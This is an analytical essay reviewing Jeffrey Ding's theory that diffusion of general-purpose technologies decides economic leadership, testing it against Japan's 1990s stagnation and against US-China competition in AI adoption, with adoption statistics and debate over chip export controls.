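The most obvious rival explanation is financial. Japanese share prices fell by about 60 percent between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and land prices began a long decline in 1991. Banks had lent heavily against land, and several large financial firms failed in 1997 and 1998. The Japan chapter of Ding's thesis doesn't assess this explanation.

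The timing suggests that the crash caused the initial slowdown. Japan's productivity growth collapsed in the early 1990s, several years before computers produced their large gains in the United States. Japan was also behind in computing during the 1980s, yet its TFP grew by 2.4 percent a year. The figures may overstate the slowdown, because firms in a slump keep workers and machines they aren't fully using, which lowers measured productivity.

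Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott made a respectable case against the financial explanation in 2002. They argued that Japanese firms had been able to finance their investments through most of the 1990s, and that the economy stagnated because productivity grew slowly and the working week had become shorter. But a banking crisis can harm an economy even when firms can still borrow. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap showed in 2008 that Japanese banks kept insolvent borrowers alive with cheap loans to avoid admitting their losses. These "zombie" firms held on to workers and customers that healthier competitors would have won, and productivity suffered most in the industries where they were common. Zombie firms were more common outside manufacturing, so bad lending could also account for Japan's weak services and strong exporters, which Ding attributes to weak diffusion.

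Comparison with Europe helps somewhat to separate the two. European countries also kept pace with the United States in making information technology but fell behind in using it. Most of them had no financial collapse on the Japanese scale, so a country could evidently miss the American boom without a banking crisis. However, the European evidence doesn't clearly point to engineers as the cause. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned firms in Britain got more out of their computers than other foreign-owned firms did, although all of them could hire from the same British labour market. They credited American management practices.

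Japan's TFP growth picked up after 2000 as computers spread through more industries, and Takuji Fueki and Takuji Kawamoto found the improvement even after adjusting for the business cycle. But Japanese banks were clearing away their bad loans in the same years, so the recovery doesn't settle whether the crash or weak diffusion had held Japan back. Most plausibly, the crash stopped Japan from catching up and weak diffusion then let the United States pull away, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

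### Was Japan too small?

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, the political scientist David Kang argues that Japan never had a chance. He puts the American population in the 1990s at 350 million and Japan's at 130 million, so Japan would have needed almost three times America's GDP per head to match its total output. The American figure is much too high. The census counted 249 million people in 1990 and 281 million in 2000. Japan had nearly half as many people as the United States and would have needed about 2.1 times America's GDP per head, which was still far out of reach.

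Kang also blames politics and culture, especially complacency and a refusal to reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, and he calculates that without these failings it could have grown at 3 percent and reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion. Three percent is a high standard, since the United States grew by only about 2.5 percent a year with a growing workforce. Some of his evidence also comes from after the stagnation began, such as the fall in the number of Japanese students in America from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, and could easily be a result of the stagnation. His argument about reform is stronger. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Ding's account, because universities were among the institutions that Japan was slow to reform.

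Ding replies that population is the wrong measure, because great powers in his account combine economic size with efficiency. He endorses political scientist Michael Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. Ding writes that at its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had 71 percent of American GDP and 85 percent of American GDP per head. With the United States set at 1, Japan's score is 0.71 × 0.85, or about 0.60.

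The figures of 71 percent for Japan's GDP and 85 percent for its GDP per head, both relative to America's, use different methods. The first uses market exchange rates, at which the strong yen made Japan look very rich. The second uses purchasing-power parity, which corrects for differences in prices. With 85 percent of American GDP per head and just under half the population, Japan had about 40 percent of American GDP at purchasing-power parity. The table applies both methods to Japan and to China, which has about 4.1 times the American population. Ding puts China's GDP at around 65 percent of America's at market rates, while the IMF and the World Bank put it at roughly 1.3 times America's at purchasing-power parity.

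| United States = 1 | GDP | GDP per head | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, early 1990s, market rates | 0.71 | 1.49 | 1.06 |
| Japan, early 1990s, purchasing-power parity | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| China, mid-2020s, market rates | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| China, mid-2020s, purchasing-power parity | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

At market exchange rates, Japan had already drawn level with the United States, though nobody in this debate believes it had, and China is still far behind. At purchasing-power parity, China has passed Japan's peak. Ding's claim that China still has further to go than Japan did therefore holds only at market rates, unless he means efficiency alone, in which case it holds by either method.

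Nor does the measure get rid of population. GDP is population times GDP per head, so Beckley's product is population multiplied by GDP per head squared:

GDP × GDP per head = population × (GDP per head)²

To score 1, China needs about 49 percent (1/√4.1) of America's GDP per head, whereas Kang's threshold was 25 percent. Japan would have needed about 145 percent. Ding is right that Kang's threshold was too low for China, but Japan's size would have held it back on this measure too. Size matters less for Ding's main question, because a country with half of America's population can still overtake it in productivity, and in 1991 Japan's productivity was only 5 percent below America's.

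### Skills in other countries

The book's statistical chapter compares software engineering skills and computerization across countries. It tests the theory's claim that skills lead to diffusion, but not the claim that diffusion leads to faster productivity growth than rivals achieve, and so to economic leadership. Computerization could also lead to skills, because a country with many computers needs programmers and has reason to train them.

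In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which skill institutions work, instead of inferring from a technology's spread that a country's institutions must have been good. Ding concedes that he hasn't done this. He replies that the institutions have changed in form, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to degrees in computer science, but still serve to broaden and systematize the engineering knowledge that a particular GPT needs. He adds that decentralized systems may respond better to changing demand for skills, but offers this only as something to investigate.

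Defining institutions by their function risks the circular reasoning that Wei and Solingen criticize, unless people can observe the function before the outcome is known. Some did in Japan's case. Michael Cusumano, for example, described the country's shortage of software engineers in 1991, when most commentators still expected Japan to win. Ronald Reagan, by contrast, repeated the claim, in two State of the Union addresses, that Japan owed its manufacturing success to having more engineers, but the counts behind that claim left out programmers and systems analysts.

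## The United States and China in artificial intelligence

In chapter 7 of his book, Ding applies the theory to artificial intelligence (AI). He reasons that if AI is a GPT, the contest between the United States and China will depend on which country adopts it more widely over several decades. He thinks the United States is better placed, because it has a wider base of engineers who can apply AI and because its businesses make more use of related technologies such as cloud computing. Nobody can yet be sure that AI is a GPT, but in a study of job advertisements that Ding cites, machine learning fitted the description better than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain.

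In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", Ding argued that most assessments overrate Chinese technology because they look only at innovation. He applied the argument to AI a year later in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. American firms had a cloud adoption rate of over 85 percent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to information technology and its use, 67 places behind the United States. It had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and less than an eighth as many per head. The United States also produced more than twice as many AI papers co-written by university and company researchers.

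Several of these figures were already old in 2024, and joint papers reflect the work of elite researchers more than the ordinary engineers Ding considers decisive. The count of practitioners is closer to what his theory requires. He said the gap existed because censorship and rules on storing data inside China made foreign cloud services hard for small businesses to use, and because many universities lacked the computers to give AI students practical experience. China's TFP growth had fallen from 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 percent in the decade after it.

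### China's plan to spread AI

By 2025 many American commentators thought China was the country pursuing diffusion. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-wrote a 2020 report that stressed China's research spending and start-ups. He and Selina Xu later argued that American companies were distracted by trying to build human-level AI while China concentrated on near-term applications.

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI+" plan in August 2025. The name means AI plus an industry, as in "AI+manufacturing". The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It targets a "penetration rate" of over 70 percent for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027, and over 90 percent by 2030. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, asked several people whether these targets apply to the six areas or to the whole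 economy, and got different answers. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* he calls the targets nearly impossible to reach and says there is no way to measure them.

Sheehan thinks such plans work mainly as signals. Officials who want promotion look for ways to act on the new priority, and private investors follow the subsidies. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into a fund for AI companies. Much of the spending in these campaigns was wasteful, but Sheehan, who talked to entrepreneurs at the time, believes it sped up the internet and AI industries.

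He doubts that the method will work as well again. Government revenue has fallen from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to about 19 percent, and private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Fitting AI into a factory is also much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app. But the richest cities still have money, robot makers work close to the factories that might buy their machines, and the plan makes it politically safer for officials to experiment. It may also encourage courts to let companies train AI on copyrighted works.

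Sheehan leans against the plan, but he also rejects Ding's "diffusion deficit". He thinks China has spent twenty years using the spread of technology to move into more valuable industries. If China adopts AI faster than the United States, he expects the reasons to be economic recovery, cheaper technology and persistent entrepreneurs.

Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire are more optimistic about the spread of AI in China in *China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy* (2026). As Chen explains in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, they credit state investment funds, a large home market, orders passed from Beijing to local governments, and big manufacturers willing to try AI in their factories. Several makers of humanoid robots have produced more than 1,000 units and won contracts with companies such as the carmaker BYD. Chen concedes that neither the robots' hands nor the models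 controlling them are good enough yet for complex factory work.

Chen and Ding agree that adoption matters more than leadership in the best models, but Chen emphasizes capital and political direction as the causes of adoption, while Ding emphasizes engineers. Some of Chen's evidence also fits leading-sector theory better than Ding's theory. A fund that backs robot makers builds up a new industry, and this counts as diffusion only when many other industries use the robots. China had about 2.03 million factory robots in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. China therefore had about five times as many robots in total, but only about a quarter more per person.

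### Why the adoption figures conflict

Depending on the measure, either country can appear to be ahead.

| Measure of AI use | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations using generative AI, 2024 survey | 65% | 83% |
| Organizations using AI, 2025 survey of North America and Greater China | 57% | 56% |
| Working-age people using generative AI, early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| People using generative AI, official count, June 2026 | no figure | over 50% |
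| Firms using AI in any business function, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | no figure |
| The same, weighted by employment, around the end of 2025 | 32% | no figure |
| Firms whose executives report using AI, around the end of 2025 | 78% | no figure |
| Larger manufacturers using AI, official count, June 2026 | no figure | over 30% |

The figures for working-age people come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The company uses data from its own software to estimate how many people use AI products, then adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. The American lead has grown since the first half of 2025, when the company's estimates were 26.3 percent for the United States and 15.4 percent for China. The American figure reached 33.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

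China's official count suggests the opposite. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports 602 million users in December 2025, and its *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports over 700 million in June. Microsoft's percentage implies only about 160 million. Microsoft counts only people aged 15 to 64, but that can't explain the gap. About 430 million Chinese are outside that age range, so even if all of them used AI, the official count would still include about 270 million people within it.

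Microsoft's figure for China is probably too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains that the figure's coverage is thin in parts of the country and leaves out AI built into other software. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives the Chinese company DeepSeek 89 percent of its home market. That share is surprisingly high given competitors as large as Alibaba, which suggests that the data may miss much of the use of competitors' tools.

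The official count is a weak measure of productive use. Of the users it covers, 76 percent ask AI questions, but only 32.5 percent use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to the *People's Daily* (2026). Chinese companies have also spent heavily to attract users. In early 2026, an Alibaba promotion swamped bubble-tea shops with orders placed through its AI model Qwen, The Wire China (2026) reported. People who order a cheap drink this way are using AI, but their use does not change how a business works.

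The American figures for firms differ partly because most firms are very small. The range of 17 to 20 percent comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which counts every firm equally regardless of size. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 37 percent for businesses with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses an expanded version of the same survey, found that weighting firms by employment raises the overall adoption rate from 18 to 32 percent.

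Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so comparing answers from before and after the change would exaggerate the growth in adoption.

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found much higher use in *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (NBER, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI, and 78 percent did in the United States. But the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and 89 percent reported no effect on labour productivity over three years. Many firms probably have people who use a chatbot but have not made AI part of how they operate. This fits Allen's finding in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*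 (2026) that about 41 percent of individuals say they use generative AI for work.

RAND's August 2026 study of 1,181 AI developers can't settle the matter, because it measures what developers build and not what anyone adopts.

In the roundtable on Ding's book, the historian Victor Seow asks who defines successful uptake. China's measured progress on its "AI+" plan depends on the definition. If officials count people who use AI, they are more than two thirds of the way to the 2027 target, but if they count larger manufacturers that use it, they are less than halfway. Ding's theory implies a stricter standard, under which many industries must use AI well enough to raise productivity. Asking firms in both countries the Census Bureau's question and weighting the answers by employment would come closer to that standard than counting app users.

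Microsoft's ranking supports Ding's distinction between invention and adoption, since the United States leads in AI models and infrastructure but ranks only 21st in use. The ranking also presents a difficulty for him, because the American advantage in engineers and cloud computing, which he considers useful, has not yet led to unusually wide use among the population. France, at 47.8 percent, and Britain, at 42.2 percent, are well ahead of the United States, and Germany is level with it.

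### Could AI break the historical pattern?

Electricity took about five decades to have its main effect on American factories. AI might spread much faster, or do the work of the engineers who would otherwise have to adapt it. It might also speed up its own development so much that no other country could catch up with the one that first built a powerful enough system.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, argued that the race would be short in a May 2026 paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In one scenario, the United States has a commanding lead by 2028. In the other, Chinese developers are level with American ones, and authoritarian states shape how the world uses AI. Anthropic called for stronger measures to keep advanced chips from Chinese laboratories. It argued that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

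Ding replied later that month in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He had found long delays in more than ten earlier GPTs. Electricity, for example, took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He acknowledged that AI could differ if it speeds up its own development, but pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents. Ding inferred that a whole economy would need far longer to make such changes.

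Ding's historical evidence that organizations change slowly is strong, but none of the earlier technologies could do research to improve itself. The OpenAI example is also less reassuring than he suggests, because the three engineers did make the changes, and better models may need less cleaning up. Ding makes fun of forecasts in which transformative AI is always two years away, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected it in 2026 or 2027. A missed date would be better evidence that the process is slow if AI progress had stalled, but it has not.

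AI has had little visible effect on the wider economy so far. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on labour productivity, and on average they expected AI to raise it by only 1.4 percent over the next three years, according to NBER. Ding would expect this at such an early stage, but it is weak evidence against Anthropic's argument, which concerns more capable systems than businesses have been using.

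If AI replaces the engineers who adapt it, the country with fewer of them stands to gain most. Ding's 2024 essay cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that China lacked five million AI workers. Cheap AI systems that do engineers' work could fill that gap and remove much of the American advantage he describes. AI that improves itself would instead favour whichever country is ahead, so the two objections to his theory imply that different countries would benefit.

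So far AI coding tools have not reduced the demand for programmers. The number of code changes that AI agents proposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, grew 28-fold between May 2025 and March 2026. The number of software developers employed in the United States still rose by 8.5 percent in 2025, to about 2.2 million. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells such tools, suggests that cheaper software leads firms to order more of it, but warns that it is too early to know the full effect on jobs.

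A short race would also reward the first mover only if others could not copy or buy its technology. At present, AI crosses borders easily. Among American companies, Airbnb uses the Chinese model Qwen for customer service, and the AI start-up Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If AI spread faster than earlier technologies, the diffusion Ding describes would take years instead of decades, but countries would still differ in how well they used it. AI that improves itself is a more serious threat to his theory, because a leading country whose AI improved faster than others could copy it might keep the benefits for itself.

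### Guarding the frontier or widening adoption

Leading-sector theory favours protecting an innovator's monopoly. In AI this means restricting exports of advanced chips and stopping rivals from training models on the output of American ones. Ding's theory favours training many more people to apply AI, strengthening links between universities and businesses, and helping ordinary firms adopt it. Chen recommends retraining workers, using government purchases to bring AI into manufacturing and public services, and supporting American robotics start-ups.

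Ding argues against export controls because, if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, China can use those years to make its own chips and build supply chains that later controls can't reach. Before the American controls of 2022, Chinese suppliers had less than 10 percent of their home market for AI chips, and three years later they had nearly half. Chen attributes this growth to the urgency the controls created, which is plausible, though China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

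Export controls on chips can slow the adoption of AI as well as its invention, because businesses need chips to run AI models. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. A shortage of computing power could keep Chinese firms from using AI widely even if they had excellent models and enough engineers. Someone who accepts Ding's theory could therefore still support export controls, depending partly on how quickly China can replace the missing chips.

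Drezner complains in the roundtable that the theory ignores politics and looks too far ahead to help policymakers. Recent Chinese experience supports the first complaint. Sheehan argues that erratic policy between 2018 and 2023 destroyed investors' trust, which more engineers would not have restored. Politics could slow adoption in the United States too, because American workers can vote where they live. By contrast, Chen points out that many workers in China's leading AI cities are migrants without local residence rights, so local officials have little political reason to respond if AI takes their jobs. Ding discusses Chinese censorship and data rules as obstacles to adoption but does not explain why a government would choose them or give them up.

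Ding gives a better answer to the complaint about time in his newsletter. He argues that a long view changes which policy makes sense now, because the benefits of export controls shrink and their drawbacks grow over ten years or more. This advice is useful to a government, but an official who will leave office in four years has little reason to follow it.
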